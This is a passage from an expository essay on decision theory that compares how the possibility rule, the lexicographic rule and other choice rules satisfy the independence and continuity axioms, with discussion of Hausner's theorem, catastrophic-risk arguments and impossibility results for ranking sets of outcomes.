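The possibility-dependent tie-break, under which the boxer cares about the other outcomes only if she has some chance of the title, also violates all three forms. The example that showed its Archimedean failure in the previous section also shows the other two. A mixture of ½A + ½B with B is worse than ½A + ½C whenever the weight on ½A + ½B is below 1, and better when that weight is 1. The mixture therefore never ties with ½A + ½C, and the set of weights at which it is at most as good as ½A + ½C is not closed.

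Expected utility passes because the utility of pa + (1 − p)c is pu(a) + (1 − p)u(c), which is linear in p, where u(a) is the expected utility of a. If a ≻ b ≻ c, the mixture's utility equals u(b) when p = (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c)), and it is lower for smaller p and higher for larger p.

The table assumes three outcomes, with A ≻ B ≻ C for the best-possible-outcome rule, the lexicographic rule and expected utility.

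| Rule | Weak independence | Strict independence | Indifference independence | Full independence | Solvability | Archimedean axiom | Mixture continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility rule | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Three-class rule | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Best possible outcome | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
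| Possibility-dependent tie-break | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Lexicographic utility | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Expected utility | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The best-possible-outcome rule has the same independence results as the possibility rule, for the same reason. The best outcome of a mixture is the better of the two mixed lotteries' best outcomes. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery therefore never reverses a preference or breaks a tie, but mixing both with A always makes them tie.

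### Which axiom excludes the contender

The table shows that Armstrong and his reader were each right about a different list of axioms. The possibility rule violates only mixture continuity on Herstein and Milnor's list. On Jensen's list, where the continuity axiom is the Archimedean one, the rule violates only strict independence. Both lists lead to expected utility, so which axiom excludes the rule depends on which list is used.

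The possibility rule satisfies completeness, transitivity, weak independence and the Archimedean axiom, so these four axioms together don't yield expected utility. Replacing the Archimedean axiom with solvability, or assuming both, doesn't change this. Textbooks contain both weak independence and the Archimedean axiom, so it is easy to combine them from different lists and wrongly assume that expected utility follows.

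Armstrong suspected that the two forms of independence he had seen were equivalent given the other axioms, and a commenter agreed. This is true if the continuity axiom is mixture continuity, because adding either form then yields expected utility, but Armstrong's own rule is a counterexample if the continuity axiom is solvability or the Archimedean axiom.

Expected utility is the only rule in the table that combines strict independence with any form of continuity, and no complete and transitive rule outside the table does so either. Adding strict independence and the Archimedean axiom to completeness and transitivity gives Jensen's list, which implies expected utility. Mixture continuity implies the Archimedean axiom, and so does solvability when strict independence holds. If a ≻ b ≻ c, solvability provides a weight on a at which the mixture of a and c ties with b. By strict independence,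 slightly raising that weight makes the mixture better than b and slightly lowering it makes the mixture worse, as the Archimedean axiom requires. An author who assumes strict independence can therefore use whichever form of continuity is most convenient, but one who assumes only the weak or indifference form of independence has to be more careful.

Ozbek suspects that neither weak nor indifference independence can replace full independence in a theorem based on his own mild continuity axiom, which solvability implies. A variant of the three-class rule shows that he is right. The possibility rule can't show this, because his framework requires certain A to be better than a 99% chance of A. In the variant, the boxer ranks a guaranteed title at the top, a guaranteed injury at the bottom, and all other lotteries together in a middle class. Mixing two middle-class lotteries with the same third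 lottery leaves both in the middle, so they remain tied. Mixing a guaranteed title or a guaranteed injury with any other lottery also gives a middle-class lottery, so no preference reverses. The rule therefore satisfies both weak and indifference independence. It also satisfies solvability, because every mixture of the title and the injury ties with everything in the middle class. Yet the rule isn't expected utility.

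### A stronger Archimedean axiom

Some authors use the name "Archimedean" for a more demanding condition. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, require that if a ≻ b, then for any third lottery c whatsoever,

pa + (1 − p)c ≻ b and a ≻ qb + (1 − q)c

for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1. In the usual version, c has to be worse than b in the first condition. Here it can be anything, and a small enough admixture of it must never destroy a strict preference.

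The possibility rule violates this version of continuity. Let a and c both be A, and let b be B. However little of A we mix into B, the result ties with A, so no q meets the condition.

The careless list becomes sound if it uses the stronger Archimedean axiom. Ghosh and colleagues cite Uyanik and Khan's theorem that this axiom is equivalent to mixture continuity for complete, transitive and convex preferences. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two lotteries that are both at least as good as b is never worse than b. Weak independence guarantees this. Suppose a and c are both at least as good as b, and a ≽ c. Mixing a and c each with c in the same proportion preserves their order under weak independence, so pa + (1 − p)c ≽ c ≽ b. Weak independence and the stronger Archimedean axiom therefore imply mixture continuity. Weak independence also implies the indifference form of independence,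 so the preferences have an expected-utility representation by Herstein and Milnor's theorem.

A reader who finds "weak independence and the Archimedean axiom" in a paper therefore has to check the formula. The axioms characterise expected utility if c can be any lottery, but if b has to lie between a and c, they also allow a rule that depends only on whether an outcome is possible. A boxer following such a rule could choose a one-in-a-million shot at the title over a comfortable career.

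Robert Aumann introduced another condition in 1962. It requires that if pa + (1 − p)c ≻ b for every p above 0, then c ≽ b. That is, if any chance of a, however small, makes the mixture better than b, then c must be at least as good as b. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, report that under full independence Aumann's condition is equivalent to mixture continuity. The possibility rule shows that the two are not equivalent without full independence, because it satisfies Aumann's condition but violates mixture continuity. It satisfies Aumann's condition because if a mixture is better than b, then b must score 0, and nothing scores less than 0, so c is at least as good as b. The lexicographic boxer violates both conditions, because any chance of A, with C otherwise, is better for her than B, but C is worse than B.

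McCarthy and colleagues mainly study agents that can't compare every pair of lotteries. If there are finitely many outcomes and such an agent satisfies full independence and mixture continuity, its preferences can still be represented by a set of utility functions. It considers lottery a at least as good as lottery b exactly when a's expected utility is at least as high as b's under every function in the set. Giving up completeness therefore doesn't make the boxer's rule compatible with these axioms.

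### Enough ties instead of continuity

*Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch 2025) shows that, under full independence, we can replace continuity with Indifferent Points, an assumption that doesn't mention limits or intermediate lotteries. With three outcomes, it requires only that the agent find two different lotteries equally good. With four outcomes, it requires three equally good lotteries that don't lie on one line. In general, with n + 1 outcomes, it requires n equally good lotteries that span a hyperplane. The paper proves that an agent with complete and transitive preferences who satisfies full independence maximises expected utility if and only if it satisfies Indifferent Points.

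In the boxer's triangle of lotteries, the proof starts from two lotteries that tie. By full independence, every lottery on the line through them ties with them, including those outside the segment between them. Lotteries on any parallel line also tie with each other. To see this, suppose p ~ p′, and shift both by the same amount to get q and q′. Then ½p + ½q′ and ½p′ + ½q are the same lottery. Since p ~ p′, this lottery ties with ½p′ + ½q′. So ½p′ + ½q ~ ½p′ + ½q′, and cancelling ½p′ gives q ~ q′. The triangle therefore consists of parallel lines of equally good lotteries. Unless everything ties, moving across the lines in one direction always leads to better lotteries, so the ranking cannot jump.

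The possibility rule has far more ties than Bauch needs, and yet it doesn't maximise expected utility. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule violates full independence, and we can find the step at which the proof breaks down. Let m = ½A + ½B and q = ¼A + ¾B. Both score 1, so they tie. If we mix each half and half with B, indifference independence, which the rule satisfies, implies that the mixtures tie as well. The first mixture, ½m + ½B, is just q. So we have

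½q + ½q ~ ½q + ½B.

Under full independence we could cancel the shared ½q and conclude that q ~ B. But q gives the boxer a 25% chance of the title and B gives her none, so her rule ranks q above B. Her rule preserves a tie when we mix both lotteries with a third, but it doesn't let us cancel a shared part from tied mixtures. If it did, the ties inside the triangle would extend to its edges and corners, and she would be indifferent between all lotteries.

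The lexicographic boxer, by contrast, satisfies full independence. But with three outcomes she has no ties, because the chances of A and B together determine the lottery. If we add a fourth outcome, such as a job as a trainer, and she is indifferent between that job and the injury, some lotteries tie. However, for given chances of A and B, the tied lotteries all lie on one line, and Bauch's axiom requires a plane.

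Indifferent Points is a weak assumption on its own. Bauch shows that for complete and transitive preferences it follows from solvability, and so from mixture continuity, but implies neither. Suppose the lexicographic boxer makes one exception and treats all lotteries that give her exactly a 50% chance of the title as equally good. She now satisfies Indifferent Points but still violates solvability, the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity. With this exception, she also violates full independence. She is indifferent between ½A + ½B and ½A + ½C, but if each is mixed half and half with A, she prefers the one without the risk of injury.

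## What remains when continuity is dropped: utilities ranked by priority

Armstrong thought that an agent without continuity could have worse preferences than ones that treat some goods as infinitely more important than others. It can if it satisfies only weak independence, which allows the possibility rule. But an agent that satisfies full independence, completeness and transitivity must maximise lexicographic utility, so its preferences can contain nothing stranger than infinitely important goods. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved this in 1954. Sixty years later, Armstrong's readers guessed that something like it might be true.

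*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) states the theorem for a finite number n of outcomes. Preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and fully independent if and only if some list of utility functions u₁, …, u_K, with K smaller than n, represents them as follows. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility under u₁. If the two are equal, the agent compares them under u₂, and so on. If preferences also satisfy the Archimedean axiom, one utility function is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

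The "if" half holds because mixing shrinks the differences at every level by the same factor, which is also why the lexicographic boxer satisfied independence. The "only if" half is harder to prove, but with three outcomes we can draw it.

### Why three outcomes allow at most two levels

A change from lottery b to lottery a can be drawn as an arrow from b to a in the boxer's triangle. Under full independence, whether the change is an improvement depends only on the arrow's direction. Its position doesn't matter, because Bauch's argument that ties carry over to parallel lines also works for strict preferences: if a ≻ b, and the arrow from b′ to a′ has the same length and direction, then a′ ≻ b′. Its length doesn't matter either, because pa + (1 − p)b lies between b and a, and full independence makes it better than b exactly when a is better than b.

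The possibility rule already fails here, because the first step from B towards A is an improvement and every later step in the same direction is neutral. The boxer with the possibility-dependent tie-break fails too, because moving from injury towards the comfortable career is an improvement for her only if she has some chance of the title.

We can picture the directions as points on a compass. By completeness, each is an improvement, a worsening or neutral, and the opposite of an improvement is a worsening. By transitivity, one improvement followed by another is an improvement. The improvements can't cover more than half of the compass, because then some of them would together return the agent to its starting point and leave it better off. So we can draw a line with no improvements on one side and no worsenings on the other.

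Unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, every neutral direction lies on this line. If one lay off it, adding enough of that direction, or of its opposite, to an improvement would produce an improvement on the wrong side of the line. So every direction strictly on one side is an improvement, and every direction strictly on the other is a worsening. The first utility, u₁, is the distance moved across the line.

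Only movements along the line remain. If they are neutral, u₁ alone determines the agent's preferences, and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. If they are not, moving one way along the line is better and moving the other way is worse. The distance moved is then the second utility, u₂, and there can be no third because no other direction is left.

For the boxer who wants the highest chance of the title and then the highest chance of a comfortable career, the line consists of the changes that don't affect her chance of the title. Her first utility gives 1 to A and 0 to B and C, and her second gives 1 to B and 0 to C. The second utility of A can be any number, because the second utility matters only when two lotteries give A the same probability. Changing it from 0 to −500 therefore changes the expected second utility of both lotteries by the same amount. More generally, Blume and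 colleagues show that adding any multiple of the higher-priority utilities to a lower-priority one doesn't change the agent's preferences.

The argument for n outcomes repeats the same step. Changes between lotteries have n − 1 independent directions. Each utility in the list uses up at least one of them, so the list has at most n − 1 entries.

One can also find the levels without choosing any utilities. In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), Fishburn showed that the hierarchy comes from sorting preference intervals, the gaps between a better lottery and a worse one, into classes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas give an exact test in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (2017). The gap between x and y is infinitely larger than the gap between s and t if, for every positive probability ε, the agent prefers a lottery that gives x with probability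 ε and t otherwise to one that gives y with probability ε and s otherwise. The boxer prefers any chance of the title, with injury otherwise, to a comfortable career for certain, so for her the gap between A and B is infinitely larger than the gap between B and C.

### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, the list of utilities may be infinite. Fishburn added an axiom that makes the list finite, but full independence doesn't imply that axiom.

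The list may even have no first entry. Suppose there is a prize for every positive whole number, each infinitely better than the one before, and consider only lotteries with finitely many possible prizes. An agent can compare any two of these lotteries by finding the best prize whose probability differs between them and choosing the lottery that makes that prize more likely. This rule is complete, transitive and fully independent, but it has no top priority, because there is always a better prize. McCarthy and colleagues prove that Hausner's theorem still holds in such cases if the levels may stand in any order at all, and that every possible order is the order of some agent's priorities.

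Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, rules out the endless ladder of prizes by extending independence to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Ordinary full independence implies that if we replace each of finitely many prizes in a lottery with something at least as good, the new lottery is at least as good, and strictly better if any replacement is strictly better. Russell's countable independence removes the restriction to finitely many prizes. The motivation comes from Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the election, and would also buy it if the Democrat won, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. The same reasoning seems just as good for a question with infinitely many possible answers.

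Let s be the lottery that gives the first prize on the ladder with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. It is better than every prize on the ladder, because for any prize, s offers some chance of something infinitely better. Countable independence therefore implies that replacing every prize in s with s itself produces a better lottery. But that new lottery gives s with certainty, so it is just s, and s would have to be better than itself. An agent that satisfies countable independence therefore can't have a ladder like this.

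Russell proves that countable independence holds exactly when the agent's preferences have a lexicographic representation in which every collection of levels has a highest member and the utilities are bounded. The first condition lets priorities descend forever but not ascend forever. An endless ascent would allow a gamble that is better than any of its own prizes, and unbounded utilities would allow one within a single level, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. Russell concludes that dropping continuity doesn't resolve the paradox, contrary to what some philosophers had hoped. Countable independence allows infinitely valuable outcomes, like salvation in Pascal's wager, but not finite values without an upper limit.

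### One utility function with infinitesimals

Armstrong called the preference for euros, with sex as a tie-breaker, a non-standard kind of expected utility maximisation. He was right if utilities can be hyperreal numbers, which the logician Abraham Robinson introduced. These include the real numbers and also positive infinitesimals, which are larger than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. If ε is one of these, we can combine a two-level list of utilities, u₁ and then u₂, into the single utility u₁ + εu₂. No real multiple of ε is as large as a positive real number, so the second term matters only when the first terms are equal.

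For the boxer, this gives A a utility of 1, B a utility of ε and C a utility of 0. A one-in-a-billion chance of the title, with injury otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.000000001, which is more than ε. A third level would add a term in ε², and so on. In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) instead gives infinitely valuable outcomes utilities of I, I² and so on, where I is an infinite hyperreal. He derives this representation from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by applying it to the ordinary outcomes and adding an axiom that puts each infinitely valuable outcome infinitely far above everything below it. He notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that such utilities were possible.

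A reader of Armstrong's post linked an article with a result like this and remarked that its sixth axiom, on page 71, seemed to strengthen independence. The article was probably H. J. Skala's *Nonstandard utilities and the foundation of game theory* (1974), which runs from page 67 to 81 of its journal volume. Some strengthening is to be expected, because neither strict independence nor indifference independence is enough by itself.

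Infinitesimals can't represent the possibility rule, because the proof that no such rule maximises expected utility works for hyperreal utilities too. (Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, brings even the worst-case rule under a theory with non-standard utilities, but only by relaxing independence as well as continuity.)

### Two ways of putting safety first

Suppose an agent wants above all to avoid some catastrophe, and otherwise wants as much value as possible. We can write these priorities down in two natural ways.

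- Rule L chooses the lottery with the lowest probability of catastrophe. If two lotteries have the same probability of catastrophe, it chooses the one with the higher expected value.
- Rule Z ranks every lottery with no risk of catastrophe above every lottery with some risk. If both lotteries are risk-free, or both are risky, it chooses the one with the higher expected value.

Blume and colleagues report a version of L by the economist John Chipman, in which the catastrophe is bankruptcy and the value is wealth. A related rule maximises the probability of reaching a target level of wealth and breaks ties by expected utility. Chipman offered it to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

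Suppose lottery a gives a value of 1 for certain, and lottery b gives a value of 10 with probability 0.99 and the catastrophe, with value 0, with probability 0.01. Both rules choose a. We then mix each lottery half and half with certain catastrophe.

| Lottery | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| ½a + ½(catastrophe) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ½b + ½(catastrophe) | 0.505 | 4.95 |

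L still chooses a's mixture, because 0.5 is less than 0.505. Z switches to b's mixture, because both mixtures are now risky and b's has the higher expected value. This reversal violates even weak independence. An agent following Z changes its mind because of an event that its choice doesn't affect, as the boxer did when she learned that the authorities might award her the title anyway.

Z satisfies only one of the four forms of independence, the indifference form. Two lotteries tie under Z only if they have the same expected value and are either both risky or both risk-free, and they still match in both respects after each is mixed with the same third lottery. L satisfies all four forms because its two criteria are expected utilities, the first of which assigns 0 to the catastrophe and 1 to everything else.

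Z and L both violate all three forms of continuity, because both rank a certain value of 1 above every gamble between a value of 10 and the catastrophe, however small the risk. Anyone who objects to Z only because it makes safety infinitely important therefore has to object to L as well.

Giving the catastrophe a large negative value does not repair Z, because for any finite penalty, a small enough risk still produces a reversal. At −1,000, the mixtures of a and b have expected values of −499.5 and −500.05, so Z no longer switches. But if b's risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, its mixture rises to about −495.5, and Z switches again. Under L, the penalty makes no difference, since expected values matter only when the probabilities of catastrophe are equal.

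Both rules work through a list of priorities. This is not very distinctive by itself, because Blume and colleagues cite a theorem of Chipman's that any complete and transitive preferences have a lexicographic representation if the list can be long enough. McCarthy and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, in which independence makes every entry in the list linear in the probabilities. Z's first entry, which is 1 for zero risk and 0 for any risk, isn't linear. It is a possibility rule applied to the catastrophe instead of the title, except that it favors the outcome being impossible.

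Possibility rules and lexicographic rules agree on the value of gaining a chance at the top good, but differ on the value of increasing a chance one already has. Under either rule, a boxer with no chance of the title would give up her comfortable career for a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Now suppose she has an even chance of the title and of a comfortable career, and can raise her chance of the title by one in a billion if she accepts the injury as the alternative. Under lexicographic utility with the title first, she takes the offer, because any increase in the chance of the title outweighs any loss of a lower good. Under the possibility rule she is indifferent, because the title is possible either way.

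This affects what the rules do in practice, where hardly any risk is exactly zero. If every option has some risk of catastrophe, Z maximises expected value and gives safety no special priority. L, by contrast, becomes a rule for minimising risk, because two options almost never have exactly the same probability of catastrophe and so the tie-break almost never applies. This is less reassuring here, where the lower priority contains everything except survival, than it was for Armstrong, who took the same fact about his euros as a reason not to worry. An agent following L would give up any amount of value to cut a 1% risk to 0.999999999%.

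Rounding the probabilities of catastrophe in L brings back the reversals that L was supposed to avoid. If the agent rounds to the nearest percent, ties become common and expected value can break them. A 0.4% risk rounds to 0 and a 0.6% risk rounds to 1%, so the agent prefers the option with the 0.4% risk. When each option is mixed half and half with a safe one, the risks fall to 0.2% and 0.3%, which both round to 0. Expected value then decides, and it may favour the riskier mixture.

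### Does rationality require continuity?

Hausner's theorem shows that the lexicographic agent differs from the expected utility maximiser only in violating continuity, so the case for excluding L rests entirely on that axiom. Many decision theorists regard it as a technical convenience. Russell thinks continuity may not be a requirement of rationality, and that the arguments for countable independence are much stronger than those for continuity.

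The usual argument against continuity appeals to catastrophic outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of someone who compares an extra dollar, a comfortable status quo and being tortured to death. The axiom requires that some high enough chance of the extra dollar be worth the remaining risk of torture. Many people think one may reasonably refuse at any odds. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, calls this refusal the anti-continuity judgement. In his example, a social planner can keep a fantastic future for certain or gamble between human extinction and the same future with one extra minute of happy life for one person. Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, rules out the gamble at any odds. If the planner cared only about avoiding catastrophe, maxipok would be ordinary expected utility maximisation with utilities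 of 0 and 1. It conflicts with continuity only because the planner also prefers the extra minute, and with that preference included, the planner is following rule L.

The standard reply is that people do cross the street for a dropped $10 bill, despite the small risk of death. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this may show that taking the risk is reasonable, but if continuity is a requirement of rationality, refusing the risk must be unreasonable. Stefánsson adds that people who cross the street may not be thinking about death. The reply does show that hardly anyone gives survival lexical priority, but it doesn't show that doing so would be irrational.

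A better version of the reply considers repeated offers. Someone who turns down a million offers of a dollar, each with a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz respond that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing isn't. This does little to defend L, which is a general policy.

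McCarthy and colleagues give a less direct argument against continuity. Mixture continuity and the stronger Archimedean axiom seem to rest on the same intuition, that a small enough change in probability can't make an enormous difference. But given full independence, the two axioms together imply completeness. Anyone who thinks an agent may reasonably be unable to compare some lotteries therefore has a reason to distrust the intuition. The argument won't persuade anyone who already accepts completeness, since the two axioms are equivalent when completeness and full independence both hold.

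#### From small losses to disaster

In 2001, the philosopher Larry Temkin argued that, given transitivity and substitution (the indifference form of independence), anyone who accepts continuity when the stakes are similar must also accept it when they are very unequal. His example is a series of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls by one dollar at a time to zero. For three neighbouring incomes, continuity looks harmless, since a high enough chance of gaining a dollar surely makes up for a small risk of losing one. Temkin argued that these easy cases together imply the extreme case, in which a chance of one extra dollar makes up for a risk of losing everything.

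Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof assumed what it set out to prove. It gave every lottery a real number equal to its expected utility, and any agent like that satisfies continuity already. They replaced it with a proof that works. Take five outcomes in descending order, and suppose that each of the middle three ties with a 90% chance of the next better outcome and a 10% chance of the next worse one. The second-best outcome then ties with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the third. If we replace the third with its own equivalent gamble, and then the fourth with its equivalent, the second-best outcome ties with this lottery:

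90% best, 9% second-best, 0.9% third, 0.1% worst.

The best this lottery can offer is one small improvement, and it carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of the worst outcome. With more outcomes, the risk gets smaller but never reaches zero. (Jensen later strengthened the result in *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom*.)

Hausner's theorem shows what an agent with full independence must accept to avoid this conclusion. Suppose the agent prefers the second-highest income for certain to every gamble between the highest income and zero. At the first level where any of these three incomes differ in utility, the two highest must have the same utility and zero a lower one, because otherwise a small enough risk of zero would be worth taking. As the income falls dollar by dollar, there must then be a first dollar whose loss reduces that utility, and no chance of gaining a dollar makes up for the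 slightest risk of losing that one.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are willing to accept a break of this kind, though not because of lexical priority. Somewhere in the series, satisfactory incomes give way to unsatisfactory ones, and they see nothing irrational in refusing to risk an unsatisfactory life for a small gain. If the boundary is vague, it is indeterminate which triple of neighbouring incomes violates continuity. The principle that continuity holds in all easy cases would then look true only because no single application of it is clearly false, like the principle that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else.

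Their objections to lexical priority itself are harder to answer. If the top dimension is continuous, the smallest loss on it outweighs any gain elsewhere. One might restrict it to two values, such as 1 for life and 0 for death, so that every difference between outcomes on that dimension is important. But a lottery's expected value can still fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so under rules with this structure, including Rule L, the smallest difference in risk is again decisive.

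#### Stefánsson's compromise

Stefánsson argues that even someone who rejects independence can't plausibly limit continuity to neighbouring outcomes and keep the anti-continuity judgement, if they want to maximise a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, when there is no risk. He replaces independence with the assumption that if the bad outcome in a gamble gets slightly worse, a higher chance of the good outcome can make up for it. If continuity holds for neighbouring outcomes, the second-best outcome ties with some gamble between the best and the third-best. We can apply the trade-off repeatedly to lower the third-best outcome step by step to the worst. By transitivity, the second-best outcome then ties with a gamble between the best and the worst, which contradicts the anti-continuity judgement.

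Stefánsson doesn't conclude that rationality requires continuity. The argument fails if continuity for neighbours and the downward trade-off both apply only to outcomes above some catastrophic threshold. Below that threshold, he considers distance continuity, under which a risk of catastrophe can be worth taking only if the prize is far enough above what the agent already has. In an example with ten outcomes, of which only the worst is catastrophic, he sets the required distance at seven places. The third-worst outcome then ties with some gamble between the best outcome and the catastrophe, but not with any gamble between the second-best outcome and the catastrophe. These conditions are consistent with each other and with the anti-continuity judgement. He finds it too extreme to refuse every risk of catastrophe no matter how large the possible improvement.

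An agent that satisfies indifference independence cannot adopt distance continuity, attractive as that middle position is. Number the ten outcomes from worst to best. Suppose outcome 3 is as good as a 60% chance of outcome 10 (otherwise catastrophe), and outcome 9 is as good as a 75% chance of outcome 10 (otherwise outcome 3). Substituting the first gamble into the second makes outcome 9 as good as a 90% chance of outcome 10 (otherwise catastrophe), since 75% + 25% × 60% = 90%. A two-in-three chance of outcome 9 (otherwise catastrophe) is then as good as a 60% chance of outcome 10 (otherwise catastrophe), and therefore as good as outcome 3. Distance continuity forbids this tie, and other probabilities lead to the same kind of contradiction. An agent that keeps independence therefore has to treat the catastrophe as either infinitely bad or finitely bad, like any other bad outcome.

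## What remains when independence is weakened: best-case, worst-case and focus rules

An agent that drops continuity but keeps full independence can only have lexicographic preferences. Weak independence permits many more rules, including Armstrong's possibility rule and many relatives of it, because it forbids reversals and broken ties but allows new ties. Some of these rules depend only on the best or worst possible outcome. Others use probabilities, but only those of the outcomes that matter most to the agent.

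### Ranking sets of outcomes

A support-only rule is in effect a ranking of sets of outcomes. Mixing two lotteries unites their supports, so for such a rule weak independence becomes a condition on non-empty sets S, T and U:

if S ≽ T, then S ∪ U ≽ T ∪ U.

Suppose the boxer finds {A, C} (title or injury) at least as good as {B} (the comfortable career). She must still find the first set at least as good as the second after the same possibilities are added to both, even possibilities that one of the sets already contains.

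A union therefore ranks between its parts. If S ≽ T, adding S to both sides gives S ≽ S ∪ T, because S ∪ S is S. Adding T to both sides gives S ∪ T ≽ T. If S and T tie, their union ties with both.

The best-possible-outcome rule passes, as the earlier table showed, and so does the worst-possible-outcome rule, which ranks each lottery by the worst outcome in its support. When U is added to two sets, U's worst outcome becomes the worst outcome of any set whose own worst outcome was better. This can create a tie between the two sets but cannot reverse their ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the two rules as maximax and maximin, for agents who know nothing about the probabilities, whereas the agents here know the probabilities but ignore them.

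The best-case and worst-case rules are also the extremes of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which the same entry sets out. If a lottery's possible outcomes, ordered from worst to best, are x₁, …, xₙ, its value is u(x₁) plus, for each later outcome xᵢ, the step u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁) multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the agent maximises expected utility. If r(p) = 1 for every positive p, the lottery's value is the utility of its best possible outcome, and if r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, it is the utility of the worst. Some less extreme choices of r produce the preferences that Allais described, which reverse under mixing. The theory can therefore violate weak independence between the extremes, though it satisfies it at both.

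A rule that combines the two, ranking sets by their best outcome and breaking ties by their worst, violates weak independence. Call three outcomes 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. The rule prefers {3, 1} to {2}, because 3 is better than 2. If we add 3 to both sets, they become {3, 1} and {3, 2}. The best outcomes now tie, and the rule prefers {3, 2} because 2 is better than 1. This reverses the original preference, which weak independence does not allow.

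The Hurwicz criterion, a weighted average of the best and worst utilities, also fails to preserve rankings when the same outcome is added to both sets. If it ranks {3, 1} at least as high as {2}, adding 3 to both sets makes {3, 2} better than {3, 1}. If it ranks {2} higher, adding 1 to both makes {3, 1} better than {2, 1}. One of these changes occurs at every weight except the two that reduce the criterion to maximin and maximax.

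Treating all possible outcomes as equally likely doesn't help either. An agent who does this prefers a certain $100 to a lottery with prizes of $80 and $90, which averages $85. If $0 also becomes possible in both cases, the averages fall to $50 and about $57, so the agent's preference reverses.

### Why such a rule can't respond to every good and bad addition

Kannai and Peleg (1984) found the common source of these failures while studying elections. A voting procedure may return several winners before a tie-break selects one, so a voter who can rank single candidates also needs to rank sets of them. Kannai and Peleg imposed two conditions on the ranking of sets.

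- Gärdenfors's principle: adding an outcome that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- Monotonicity: if S ≻ T and the outcome x belongs to neither set, then S ∪ {x} ≽ T ∪ {x}.

If there are at least six outcomes, none of them tied, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets meets both conditions.

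The proof first shows that every set ties with the pair of its worst and best members. For example, if higher numbers are better, {4} is better than {2, 3, 4} by Gärdenfors's principle. Adding 1 to both sets then gives {1, 4} ≽ {1, 2, 3, 4} by monotonicity. Similarly, {1, 2, 3} is better than {1}, and adding 4 to both gives {1, 2, 3, 4} ≽ {1, 4}.

If {4} were better than {2, 5}, adding 1 to both sets would give {1, 4} ≽ {1, 2, 5}. Filling in the middle members, which makes no difference, turns this into {1, 2, 3, 4} ≽ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. That contradicts Gärdenfors's principle, because 5 is better than everything in the first set. So {2, 5} ≽ {4}, and since {4} is better than {3}, {2, 5} is better than {3}. Adding 6 to both sets gives {2, 5, 6} ≽ {3, 6}, and filling in the middle gives {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} ≽ {3, 4, 5, 6}. This also contradicts the principle, because 2 is worse than everything in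 the second set.

Six is the smallest number of outcomes for which this works. Write 25 for every set whose worst member is 2 and whose best is 5, and similarly for other pairs. With five outcomes, both conditions are met by the ranking 5, 45, 35, 25, 4, 34, then 3, 24 and 15 tied, then 23, 2, 14, 13, 12, 1, from best to worst.

Monotonicity is weaker than weak independence because it applies only to strict preferences, and only when the added outcome is in neither set. Weak independence also applies when one of the sets already contains the added outcome, and three outcomes are then enough for a contradiction. Suppose the boxer's rule satisfies weak independence and Gärdenfors's principle, with A ≻ B ≻ C. As before, {A, C} ties with {A, B, C}.

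- If {B} ≽ {A, C}, adding C to both gives {B, C} ≽ {A, C}, so {B, C} is at least as good as {A, B, C}. But adding a chance at the title to {B, C} should have improved it.
- If {A, C} ≽ {B}, adding A to both gives {A, C} ≽ {A, B}, so {A, B, C} is at least as good as {A, B}. But adding the risk of injury to {A, B} should have made it worse.

With only two outcomes, the three-class rule ranks {A} above {A, B} and {A, B} above {B}, as Gärdenfors's principle requires.

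In *An Impossibility Theorem on Extending Orders*, Denicolò (1994) derives another impossibility result from a different condition, that {x, z} must be better than {y, z} whenever x is better than y. Best-case rules break it when z is the best of the three, and worst-case rules break it when z is the worst. Under weak independence, the comparison between {B} and {A, C} also rules out this condition, because however the boxer ranks them, he must rank either {B, C} at least as high as {A, C}, or {A, C} at least as high as {A, B}.

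When there are three or more outcomes of different value, any complete and transitive support-only rule that satisfies weak independence will sometimes give no weight to a newly possible good or bad outcome. For example, a boxer who follows the best-case rule and already has a chance at the title is indifferent to a new risk of injury, while one who follows the worst-case rule and already risks injury is indifferent to a new chance at the title.

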